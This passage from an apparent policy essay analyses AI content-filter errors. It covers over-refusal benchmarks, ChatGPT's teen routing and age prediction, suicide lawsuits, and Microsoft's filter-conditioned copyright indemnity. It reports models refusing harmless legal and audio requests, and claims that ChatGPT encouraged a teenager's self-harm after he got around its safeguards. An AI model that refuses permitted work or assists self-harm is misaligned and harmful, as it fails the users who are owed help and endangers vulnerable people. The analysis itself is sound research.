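Qwen2-Audio and MiMo-Audio had similarly low over-refusal rates, but MiMo-Audio's was low partly because it refused little of anything. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused as many harmful sentences as Qwen2-Audio but nearly four times as many harmless recordings, so better accuracy could have spared its users most of those harmless refusals without answering more harmful sentences. GPT-Audio refused equally often with and without the background sound, which suggests that it hardly used the sound.

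In criminal law, harmless work often involves descriptions of violence. Kucherenko and colleagues tested four small models that a court or law firm can run on its own machines to keep case files confidential. They asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments, in three languages. Llama 3.1 refused 19.0 percent of the time, and 40.3 percent when the request began by saying that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused at most 0.3 percent of the time, with or without this explanation. Anyone can make an unverified claim like this, so it shouldn't count for much, but it shouldn't make a model more likely to refuse an honest professional.

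### Why a benchmark rate is not a rate in ordinary use

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 66 percent refusal rate comes from recordings that the researchers chose because they were likely to confuse a model. Few ordinary requests resemble them, so the figure doesn't show how often users get refused. If one request in 1,000 did resemble them, and the model refused 66 percent of those, those wrongful refusals would make up about 0.07 percent of all requests.

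There is also no standard way to convert a model's refusal rate on a benchmark into its rate on real documents. In German, without the legal introduction, Llama 3.1 refused 16.4 percent of the OR-Bench prompts that Kucherenko and colleagues used and 25.6 percent of the paragraphs from real judgments. Gemma 4 refused 4.4 percent of the prompts and 0.1 percent of the paragraphs. The tasks differed too, since the benchmark prompts asked questions and the judgments needed summarizing, but a lawyer using the benchmark to choose a model for summarizing judgments would face the same difference.

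Benchmarks also usually test a model alone, while a product may add filters on its input and output. Several people in the AI Studio thread reported that the Gemini app accepted requests that AI Studio blocked. Testing the model through one interface can therefore miss most of the refusals in another.

An outsider could avoid some of these problems by sending the same realistic prompts to the same product at regular intervals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes such an audit. A similar record for the Gemini app would have shown whether refusals jumped on August 26.

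### Who complains, and who doesn't

A developer without such a record depends on complaints, which are a poor sample of its errors. Someone whose short story gets blocked knows immediately and knows whom to blame, but someone whose computer is attacked may never learn that the attacker used a chatbot.

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 10,000 requests, at a cost of $2 each, and lets through 10 harmful ones, at a cost of $2,000 each. Each type of error costs $20,000 in total. If users complain about 1 percent of the wrongful blocks and nobody traces a miss to the developer, the developer receives 100 complaints about strictness and none about leniency. A developer that relied on complaints would loosen a filter that might already be about right.

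Some of the complaints will also come from people the filter was right to block. One user in the AI Studio thread estimated that at least 70 percent of the blocks they encountered were false positives, but users judge blocks by their own intentions rather than by the policy Google applies.

Complaints can also make false positives look less harmful than they are, because many people leave without complaining. The 1,700 replies to Woodward amount to about one for every 150,000 of the app's monthly users, whom AppGoblin estimates at roughly 257 million. Forum threads overrepresent people who care enough to keep trying. A casual user who got one strange refusal and switched to a competitor's app would appear only in Google's usage figures, where that loss is mixed with losses from every other change to the product.

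So a developer can't infer b from the number of complaints. It could estimate the effect on departures by applying Kireyev's method to its own logs and following users for months rather than for one message. Even then, the strictest filters are the hardest to study. Llama-2-13b-chat, for example, refused 68 percent of risky prompts, often so predictably that it answered too few similar prompts for a precise comparison.

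### When users can leave easily, and when they can't

Competition can make wrongly refusing a request very expensive for the developer. Suppose such a false positive costs users $2 and could lose the developer a customer worth $100 in future profit, while the developer bears half of the $2,000 harm from a miss. The joint threshold, which weighs the users' $2 against the full $2,000, is about a 0.1 percent probability of harm.

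| A customer leaves after one false positive in | Developer's expected loss per false positive | It blocks when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $0.05 | about 0.005% |
| 100 | $1 | about 0.1% |
| 20 | $5 | about 0.5% |

In the bottom row, the developer loses more from a false positive than the user does, so b exceeds 100 percent. This can happen because most of the $100 goes to a competitor and isn't lost to society. When users can switch very easily, a developer therefore has a reason to block too little, and third parties bear the extra misses.

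Easy switching also lowers H, because malicious users can leave as easily as honest ones, so some loosening makes sense for everyone. In the worst case, each developer loosens its filter because the others might, even though a block would have worked if all of them had kept it.

There is some evidence that refusals shift users between models. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, to estimate how people choose between models when some refuse risky prompts. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. The paper estimates that requiring every model to follow the same refusal policy could help the proprietary models gain share. Such a rule would also lower b, since other models would refuse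 the same prompts.

Many users can't switch so easily. *Google Pixel owners say 'Geminification' has 'ruined' their phones* (Wood, 2026) reports on people unhappy that Gemini had replaced Google's older assistant on phones they already owned. They can install another chatbot, but replacing the built-in assistant takes more effort, and changing phones costs hundreds of dollars. In *I canceled Google AI Plus after the downgrade*, Velasco (2026) describes canceling a $5-a-month subscription after the October cuts but still using Gemini for free, partly because it worked so well with Android phones. Velasco canceled because of a cut in service rather than a refusal, but a false positive could easily have the same effect, and Google has no subscription to lose when the user is already on the free plan.

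Deployers can find it harder than consumers to switch models, because they have built software around one model's behavior. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* described an earlier case, in which an update to Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently disabled the settings that let developers relax its filters. Jack Darcy, a software developer in Brisbane, was building a service for trauma survivors, who needed to describe sexual violence that the filters now blocked. Darcy could switch to another model only after testing how it handled the same accounts, and survivors would face refusals until then.

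The developer probably bears the smallest share of the burden of a refusal when the model runs on the customer's own machines, as in the criminal-law study. If a court clerk's offline copy of Llama refuses to summarize a judgment, Meta, which made the model, loses no sale and receives no error report. It will find out only if the clerk reports the refusal or a researcher tests the same kind of document.

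## ChatGPT's protections for minors: lawsuits over misses, inconvenience for adults

Families can sue when someone dies after long conversations with a chatbot, and dozens have done so since 2024. People whose chatbot refuses a harmless request can complain or leave, but can rarely sue. Over the same period, OpenAI built safeguards into ChatGPT for teenagers and people in distress, which are also triggered by adults who are not in distress.

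### The lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She argued that the app was defectively designed, partly because it did not check users' ages, and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit proceed. The company had argued that its chatbot was a service and so fell outside product liability law. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the court treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features. The judge was also not prepared to hold that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech.

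Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, emphasized that the court had kept the app's two founders as defendants. In January 2026, Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The ruling showed that such a claim can go forward, but no jury decided whether the app was defective.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their son Adam had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and instructed him in self-harm, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. They claim defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

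According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but nothing ended the conversations. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. Both accounts can be true, in which case the mechanism triggered often and the dispute is largely about what it should have done next.

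In February 2026, a California court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including Raine, before a single court in San Francisco. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The main question was still open, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described the families as learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible at all.

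Other lawsuits add to what a miss could cost OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14. Some claims involve adults and third parties. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) covers one case over Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother and another over his subsequent suicide. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

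### How product liability works

Most of these suits claim both negligence and strict liability. To prove negligence, the plaintiff has to show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the injury. Under strict liability, a company can be liable for an injury from a defective product no matter how careful it was, but the plaintiff still has to prove the defect and its connection to the injury.

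Adam Raine's parents have to show that ChatGPT's design was defective, because its behavior toward him was not a fault in a single copy. Many US states require plaintiffs to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible change that would have reduced a foreseeable risk and whose absence made the product unreasonably dangerous. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California has let plaintiffs prove a design defect in either of two ways. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, an argument that *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) attributes to the Raines. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

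When a court weighs a product's risks against its benefits, it can consider what a safer design would cost and how it would make the product worse for other consumers, so OpenAI can argue that a stricter filter would have refused too many harmless conversations. That argument is weaker in Adam Raine's case, because software had already flagged many of his messages. It is stronger in the suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, whose father told KQED that "eudaimonia" (a term from Greek ethics for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. A filter triggered by such words would also block many students discussing philosophy, so a better safeguard would have to recognize where the whole conversation was heading.

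National Law Review also noted that AI developers say they often can't explain why a model chose particular words, which makes it hard to identify the design choice behind a harmful answer. This seems a smaller obstacle when the complaint is about a missing safeguard. A company either included or left out an age check, or a rule that ends a conversation after repeated warnings.

A separate claim, failure to warn, alleges that the company did not tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about. By itself, this claim gives the developer a reason to add notices, which do not block any users.

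OpenAI may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law that protects online services from suits over content that others post. That defense looks weak for text that OpenAI's own model generated. Even a successful defense can be expensive. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) points out that courts now examine particular features, so companies face costly demands for internal documents and test results well before trial.

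### Sending sensitive conversations to another model

On September 2, 2025, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said the work was already underway, so the lawsuit can't have prompted all of it.

The router was running by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router switches models one message at a time and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked. The Decoder reported that users got no notice unless they asked. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield found that paying users were angry that they couldn't turn the router off, including one who complained of "silent overrides".

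Many of the complaints came from people who liked GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer style. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says the coordinated lawsuits arise from the same model. Some of OpenAI's paying customers were therefore attached to a model that plaintiffs called defective. The Decoder warned that the complainants on Reddit were unusually engaged users and that most people never choose a model.

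In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that working with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65 to 80 percent fewer answers that fell short of its standards. This figure measures how well the model handles people in distress, not how many ordinary conversations the router diverted.

OpenAI later added "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into another for a limited time. Without them, a classifier limited to the current conversation can rate a message harmless when earlier conversations would show a risk. The added context could reduce both missed risks and false alarms, but OpenAI has to keep notes on some users' moments of crisis.

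### Guessing who is under 18

Two weeks after the routing announcement, OpenAI's chief executive published *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), which described a plan to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. He promised to "default to the under-18 experience" if a user's age was in doubt.

The age prediction system began rolling out in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its predictions are based on how long an account has existed, when the person is active, how their use changes over time and what age they gave. In August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) connected with the lawsuits over harm to young people. ChatGPT automatically puts anyone it classifies as a minor into this version, even if they gave an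 adult's date of birth.

The only public error rate is for minors the system misses. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had at times misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people. OpenAI has not given a rate for adults misclassified as minors.

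That rate matters a great deal because most users are adults. Suppose 800 million adults use ChatGPT and the system wrongly flags 5 percent of them. The teen version would then have 40 million adults along with the 88 million minors the system correctly identified, so nearly a third of its users would be adults. Outsiders can't tell from the 12 percent figure whether the real number is anywhere near that.

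### What a misclassified adult has to do

The teen version of ChatGPT reduces graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, among other things. In Altman's example, ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but it should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even for creative writing. A novelist mistaken for a 16-year-old would lose that help. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also describes homework reminders that encourage teenagers to work through a problem when they seem to want a shortcut. A university student mistaken for a minor might also get these reminders.

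An adult placed under ChatGPT's protections for minors can have them removed by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or, in Italy, both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once an adult has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

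In January, OpenAI promised misclassified users that they would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. By late November, OpenAI still promised on its help page that adults could take an age check at any time if a new prediction had moved them out of the adult version, but it told people in other situations to see whether the option was available to them. The mobile apps showed the option to some people who couldn't use it.

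TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had put long-standing subscribers in the teen version, and suggested that late-night use or questions about teenage topics might be enough to trigger the switch. Many users objected more to being asked for a selfie to verify their age than to the extra step, and one Reddit user threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked them for a selfie. Altman had acknowledged that asking adults for ID compromised their privacy, but called it "a worthy tradeoff".

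The check is probably quick for most adults, but if it took each of the 40 million in the example five minutes, they would spend about 3.3 million hours on it in total. Misclassifying adults also costs OpenAI money. It shows no ads in the teen version, so it earns less from each misclassified adult on a plan with ads until they verify, and it presumably pays Persona for the checks.

### Why the adult can't recover the loss

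An adult who loses a week's work to a wrongful block usually has no product liability claim. The economic loss rule generally limits such claims to injuries to people and damage to other property. Contract law governs complaints about the product's own performance.

The California case *Seely v. White Motor Company* (1965) shows how the rule works. Seely bought a truck for his hauling business, but it bounced so violently that he couldn't use it normally. He recovered his payments and lost profits because the manufacturer had broken a written warranty. The court explained that strict liability would not have covered those losses, since they were purely commercial.

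The novelist is in the same position as Seely, but has no warranty. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms offered ChatGPT "as is" and capped damages at the greater of $100 or the last twelve months' fees. For someone who pays $20 a month, the cap is $240, however much work they lost. A subscriber who paid for GPT-4o and was given another model without being told might do better under consumer protection law, which can require refunds for misleading sales.

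Another part of Section 230, subsection (c)(2), may protect OpenAI even if the contract doesn't. It shields online services that act in good faith to restrict access to material they consider obscene, excessively violent or "otherwise objectionable". Congress was thinking of websites that remove other people's posts, and it is unclear whether declining to write something new counts as restricting access to it. But a federal appeals court observed in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) that this protection can extend to a company that helped create the content. Section 230 may therefore protect OpenAI more when it blocks too much than when its model writes something harmful.

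| | Minor or person at risk whom the safeguards miss | Adult whom the safeguards wrongly restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loss | Injury or death | Time, work, privacy |
| Main legal claim | Strict liability, negligence, wrongful death | Breach of contract |
| Likely limit on damages | What a jury awards | $100 or a year's fees |
| Section 230 | Weak defense for text the model wrote | Possible defense under (c)(2) |

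### New laws in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Older versions of ChatGPT stay under the previous rules, but a substantial update can count as a new product.

Under the directive, people can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized harm to their mental health, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Companies can't contract out of this liability. In complicated cases, a court can presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it probably was and would otherwise find it excessively difficult to prove. These rules increase the developer's share of the harm from a miss.

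The directive will rarely help someone whose harmless request ChatGPT refused. It defines a defect as a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect, and its preamble excludes purely economic loss. A refusal could qualify if it led to one of the listed kinds of harm. For example, a filter might stop an AI agent halfway through reorganizing a family's photo collection and corrupt the files. Someone whose only loss is the money they paid for a service that keeps refusing would have to rely on consumer contract law, which in the EU can give them a partial refund.

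Recent US legislation also mostly targets misses. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Another California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In September 2025, Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems.

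### What one-sided liability does to the threshold

The lawsuits increase OpenAI's share of the harm from misses but barely change its share of the harm from false positives, so by the threshold formula it should restrict more people. Whether that is too many depends on how many it restricted before. Using the earlier figures of $2 for a false positive and $2,000 for a miss, suppose the developer always bears 5 percent of the cost of a false positive.

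| Developer's share of the harm from a miss | It restricts when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1%, before the lawsuits | about 0.5% |
| 5% | about 0.1%, the joint threshold |
| 50%, if plaintiffs usually win | about 0.01% |

When its share was 1 percent, the developer let through conversations that it should have stopped. Lawsuits that raised its share to 5 percent would fix that, and more liability would make the filter too strict only above that level. If chatbot companies paid almost nothing for misses before 2024, then some of the new inconvenience for adults comes from correcting filters that were too lenient.

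The developer's choice of threshold also depends on the kind of liability. Suppose a court could work out the joint threshold and made the developer pay only for misses that a laxer setting let through. The developer would then choose the joint threshold, even though it bears just 5 percent of the cost of false positives, because a stricter filter would bring more complaints without reducing damages. A negligence rule, or a well-applied risk-benefit test, can therefore protect misclassified adults who have no claim of their own.

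Real courts will find this difficult. A jury hears about one person who died and sees the messages that came before, but it doesn't hear from the adults a stricter filter would have refused. A company that can't predict where a jury will draw the line has good reason to be very cautious, since it may owe millions if its filter is slightly too lax but will get only complaints on Reddit if the filter is much too strict. For the same reason, OpenAI gains more from correctly identifying more minors than from mistaking fewer adults for minors.

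### When caution does the damage

A refusal can hurt someone in a crisis. A person who has finally told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may get a stock reply and a phone number, then close the app. Someone who asks what to do after taking too many pills may lose time because the topic triggers a filter. The economic loss rule would not block a lawsuit over that injury, and a court could find that an ordinary consumer expects better of a product that claims to support people in distress.

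Such a suit would still be hard to win. The family would have to show that a better answer would have prevented the harm, and American law generally doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger. An exception covers people who start to help and do it carelessly, and it might apply to a company that has trained its model to respond to crises. But liability under that exception would raise OpenAI's share of the cost only for refusals that end in injury, and the novelist would still have no claim. It would push the company to improve its answers in crises, which its work with mental health experts was already meant to do.

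Altman's rule for teenagers is more worrying in this respect. A 15-year-old may want to talk about suicide because a friend has died or because they are frightened by their own thoughts. If ChatGPT refuses to discuss it, the refusal prevents less harm than the threshold calculation assumes and may cause some. The effect depends largely on whether the model changes the subject or continues the conversation and encourages the teenager to talk to an adult.

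Companies can also avoid liability by withdrawing a feature. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. The month before, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots, saying it might unintentionally lead to a total ban on their use by minors. A company will withdraw a feature too readily if it pays for the injuries while users get most of the benefit, and uncertainty about how courts will rule makes this worse.

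OpenAI's planned erotic mode for adults is a weaker example. The company postponed it indefinitely in March 2026, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems. Its wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed the plan. The age check missed 12 percent of minors, which could have given millions of teenagers access to the mode, so waiting made sense regardless of who would have paid for the harm. The delay also gives OpenAI a commercial reason to improve its age predictions, since Altman had suggested that erotic content would increase revenue.

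## Microsoft's copyright indemnity: cover that requires the filters to stay on

Copyright owners can sue a business for publishing text that an AI model copied from their work, even if the business didn't know where the text came from. Microsoft offers many of its customers an indemnity that takes over this risk, provided they keep its filters on. A customer that turns a filter off to avoid false positives loses the indemnity, so it has to decide how many false positives it will accept to stay covered.

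### What Microsoft pays, and for whom

In September 2023, Microsoft announced that it would defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and pay any judgment or settlement (Lucariello, 2023, *Microsoft Announces New Generative AI Copyright Commitment*). Microsoft's volume licenses also oblige customers to defend Microsoft against some intellectual property claims, but that obligation doesn't apply to output covered by the commitment.

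The promise, now called the Customer Copyright Commitment, has since expanded. At first it covered only paid commercial Copilots, not free products, consumer products or custom-built Copilots. Microsoft then extended it to the Azure OpenAI Service, which deployers use to build their own products on OpenAI's models, and in June 2025 to Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom agents. The commitment also applies to Anthropic's models when Microsoft supplies them inside a covered product. But a customer who connects an outside model to Copilot Studio is not covered for that model's output, unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the safeguards required there.

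Microsoft's cover has several conditions. The customer must have sufficient rights to the material it feeds into the model, and must not use the output in a way that it knows, or should know, is likely to infringe. The customer must not have disabled, evaded or interfered with the product's content filters or other safety systems while producing the disputed output. If the customer can configure those systems, it must also adopt a list of safeguards that Microsoft publishes separately. The commitment does not cover trademark claims.

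The filter condition is broader than its purpose requires. It applies to every content filter in the product, and Microsoft doesn't have to show that the disabled or evaded filter would have prevented the copying. Under a literal reading, a deployer that evaded a violence filter could lose its cover for a song lyric copied in the same answer. However, Azure lets customers adjust some filters, and choosing a setting that Microsoft offers may not count as disabling them.

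### The safeguards a deployer must keep

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the requirements for Azure OpenAI. Every deployer must include a metaprompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, that tells the model to avoid copyright infringement. It must also test its product for copied material, deal with any significant copying that persists, and keep a report of the results. Products that generate open-ended text or code also need two filters.

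| Output | Filter for protected material | Filter for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Must block matches | Must block |
| Code | Must block matches, or label them so that the deployer can follow the cited license | Must block |
| Images and speech transcription | No extra requirement | No extra requirement |

The protected-material filter checks output for matches with known works, such as lyrics or news articles. *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety* (Shao, 2024) presented it as a response to customers' worries about infringement claims. The filter can't identify who owns the rights, so it may block a music publisher's app from quoting the publisher's own lyrics. The publisher can't switch the filter off without losing the indemnity cover.

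Deployers can have the filter label matching code instead of blocking it, an option they don't have for text. A license often allows anyone to reuse code on certain terms, so the label lets the deployer keep the code and comply with those terms. Deployers can also show users an answer before the filter has finished checking it, which makes the product feel faster, but Microsoft won't cover text that the filter then flags.

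A deployer that wants Microsoft to defend it must prove that it met the requirements, which can change. According to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) for August, the list of safeguards now applies to every covered product with configurable controls, even if the customer keeps the default settings. Customers generally get six months to adopt a new safeguard for an existing service, but a requirement for a new feature can apply immediately. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) described the August edit as a minor clarification of its language on responsible use and did not name the copyright commitment. Two months earlier, Microsoft had deleted the clause that named Copilot Studio as a covered product. Copilot Studio remained covered, but SAMexpert found no mention of the deletion in Microsoft's announcement. A deployer that misses a new requirement could lose its cover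 while still losing money to the filters' false positives.

Other developers offer similar indemnities. Under their 2025 terms, OpenAI withheld its indemnity for API output from customers who disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant filters, and Google excluded those who disregarded or got around its filters and source citations. Anthropic had no separate filter condition, but it excluded claims arising from a breach of its agreement, which could include bypassing its safeguards. Amazon's indemnity covered only its own models, so a deployer that used another company's model through Bedrock had to rely on that company's terms.

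### Why a seller promises to pay

These indemnities work much like product warranties. Wehrt's *Warranties* (1998) defines a warranty as a seller's promise to take specified measures if the product performs badly. Economists have found several reasons to offer one. The simplest is insurance, because a cautious buyer will pay a little more to avoid a large loss.

A warranty can signal quality, an idea that goes back to the economist Michael Spence's work in the 1970s. Suppose two developers sell models that look alike. The careful one spends $100 per customer and expects $5 in claims over copying by its model. The careless one spends $90 and expects $30 in claims. If customers bear the claims and can't tell the models apart, the careless developer wins by charging $90. If each developer promises to pay the claims, the careful one can charge $105, while the careless one must charge $120. Buyers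 can believe the promise because a court will enforce it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, went further, arguing that buyers will read anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality.

Copyright indemnities probably signal little about a model's quality. Chapman and Meurer (1989), in *Efficient Remedies for Breach of Warranty*, pointed out that warranties tend to be uniform within an industry even when quality varies, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that warranties signal quality. The large AI developers fit this pattern, since they all offer an indemnity. A signal also weakens when sellers rarely have to pay. Golding, in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, studied the case in which some buyers with defective products never claim. Copyright owners have mostly sued AI developers rather than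 their customers, so even a developer with a careless model can offer customers an indemnity fairly cheaply.

In *A theory of the consumer product warranty* (1981), the legal scholar George Priest argued instead that a warranty assigns each loss to the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. This applies Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider to a contract that the seller writes. If neither party can prevent the loss, it goes to the one that can insure against it more cheaply. A refrigerator warranty may cover the motor, which fails because of problems at the factory, but not the door, which the owner can break.

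Microsoft's conditions fit this theory well. The model's developer chose the training data. Microsoft sells access to the model and builds the filters, so it is much closer to that choice than the deployer. The deployer knows whether it has the rights to its own documents. It also decides how to use the output in trade, which is usually what a trademark claim is about.

In *Comment on A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty*, Whitford (1982) agreed with Priest that such considerations influence warranties but denied that they explain everything. Two-thirds of the warranties in Priest's sample made customers pay to ship a broken product to the manufacturer. Priest suggested that customers who live near a service center would rather pay for shipping than for a more expensive warranty. Whitford replied that manufacturers might include the clause because it discourages claims, including those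 for defects the manufacturer could repair more cheaply than the customer. Microsoft's demand for a test report can be read in the same two ways. The deployer is the natural party to keep such records, but a deployer that loses its report could also lose its cover, even if the report would have made no difference to the copying.

### When both sides can be careless

Priest's theory works best when it is obvious which party could have prevented each loss. But a copied answer may result from the model, the filter, the deployer's instructions or the way somebody used the text. Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, analyzed products that depend on the care of both buyer and seller. Moral hazard means taking less care because somebody else will pay, and with these products it can affect both parties.

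Suppose a claim causes a loss L, of which the seller pays w and the buyer pays L − w. A precaution that costs c and lowers the chance of a claim by d is worth taking if d × L exceeds c. But the seller takes a precaution of its own only if d × w exceeds c, and the buyer only if d × (L − w) does. Each therefore has the right incentive only if it bears the whole loss, which they can't both do. The usual compromise is a partial warranty, under which both take somewhat too little care.

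Suppose a claim costs $1 million. Microsoft can spend $6,000 to lower the chance of a claim by one percentage point, and the deployer can spend $5,000 to lower it by another point. Each precaution prevents $10,000 of expected loss, so both are worth taking. But Microsoft will act only if it bears more than $600,000 of the claim, and the deployer only if it bears more than $500,000. Those shares add up to more than $1 million, so no split of the claim will lead both to act.

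Making cover conditional on a precaution can work where splitting the loss fails. If the deployer's precaution is to keep a filter on, Microsoft can agree to pay the whole claim when the filter was on and nothing when it was off. Microsoft then has a full incentive to improve the model and the filter, and the deployer spends its $5,000 because it would otherwise face the entire risk. This only works for precautions that Microsoft can check afterward. Filter settings leave records, but how attentively an employee read an answer before publishing it doesn't, so the contract relies there on what the customer should have known.

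### When a deployer keeps the filter on

Part of the deployer's cost of keeping a filter on comes from false positives, and Microsoft influences that cost when it builds the filter.

A hypothetical deployer's writing assistant produces a million answers a month, and each wrongful block costs the deployer an average of 50 cents in refunds and lost customers. With the filter off, the deployer has a 1 in 2,000 chance each month of a claim that costs $2 million to fight and settle, which is an expected loss of $1,000. With the filter on and the other conditions met, Microsoft pays any claim, so the deployer should keep the filter on as long as wrongful blocks cost it less than $1,000 a month. The break-even point is 2,000 wrongful blocks a month, or 0.2 percent of its answers.

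The next table shows what happens at three possible thresholds. All amounts are per month.

| Filter | Wrongful blocks | Deployer's loss from them | Expected claims if the filter is on | Deployer's choice | Total loss after that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 200 | $100 | $400 | On | $500 |
| Medium | 1,000 | $500 | $200 | On | $700 |
| Strict | 3,000 | $1,500 | $50 | Off | $1,000 |

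The strict filter would stop the most copying if it were left on, but this deployer switches it off, so it gives copyright owners no protection. The loose filter has the lowest total loss.

If Microsoft cared only about the claims it had to pay, it would prefer the medium filter to the loose one. It would like the strict filter even more, because a deployer that switches the filter off loses its cover, so it costs Microsoft nothing. In the threshold formula, the indemnity raises Microsoft's share of the harm from a miss, *a*, to nearly 100 percent for deployers that comply, while its share of the false positives, *b*, stays low.

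But Microsoft also wants to sell the service, and SAMexpert describes the commitment as a selling point with large companies. With the loose filter, the cover is worth $900 a month to the deployer, which avoids a $1,000 risk but loses $100 to wrongful blocks. If Microsoft can add that value to the model's price, it earns up to $500 after paying the expected claims. With the medium filter, the cover is worth $500 and earns Microsoft at most $300, while with the strict filter it earns Microsoft nothing. Chapman and Meurer argue more generally that even a monopolist gains by offering efficient warranty terms, because it can charge for the extra value.

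This depends on the deployer knowing how many wrongful blocks to expect. If the deployer learned the number only after building its product, it would have paid the same for the medium filter as for the loose one, and Microsoft would have had no reason to choose the loose one. Testing the filter on realistic requests before signing therefore informs the deployer and also gives Microsoft a reason to care about the result.

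A deployer's finances will also affect its choice. A startup with only $100,000 can't lose $2 million, so it values the same risk at $50 a month and switches off even the loose filter. Shavell's work on firms that cannot pay would predict this. A large publisher that fears a public lawsuit might keep the strict filter.

### Filters kept for legal cover

The deployer in this example would keep the medium filter on even if it caught nothing. Wrongful blocks cost the deployer $500, but keeping the filter on spares it a $1,000 risk. Since Microsoft pays when the filter misses something, the deployer has little reason to check whether the filter works. Terms like Microsoft's can therefore lead deployers to treat a safeguard as a formality. Deployers may also keep filters in places where filters do no good, or tolerate a bad one because complaining is more trouble than the blocks are.

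The testing requirement partly counters this, because the deployer has to look for copied material and deal with what it finds. But Microsoft asks for the report only if a claim arrives, so a deployer that expects no claim may do the minimum.

I don't think the deployer's motive matters much if the filter works.

 

A jailbreak filter protects people whom an attacker might otherwise harm with the model's help, even if the deployer runs it only to keep its copyright cover. Microsoft has good reason to make the copyright filter catch real copies, because it pays when a complying deployer's product copies something. Its incentive to limit false positives is weaker. Only the prospect of lost sales pushes it to do so, and that pressure comes only from deployers who measure their losses from false positives and are willing to leave.

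### No warranty for a wrongful block

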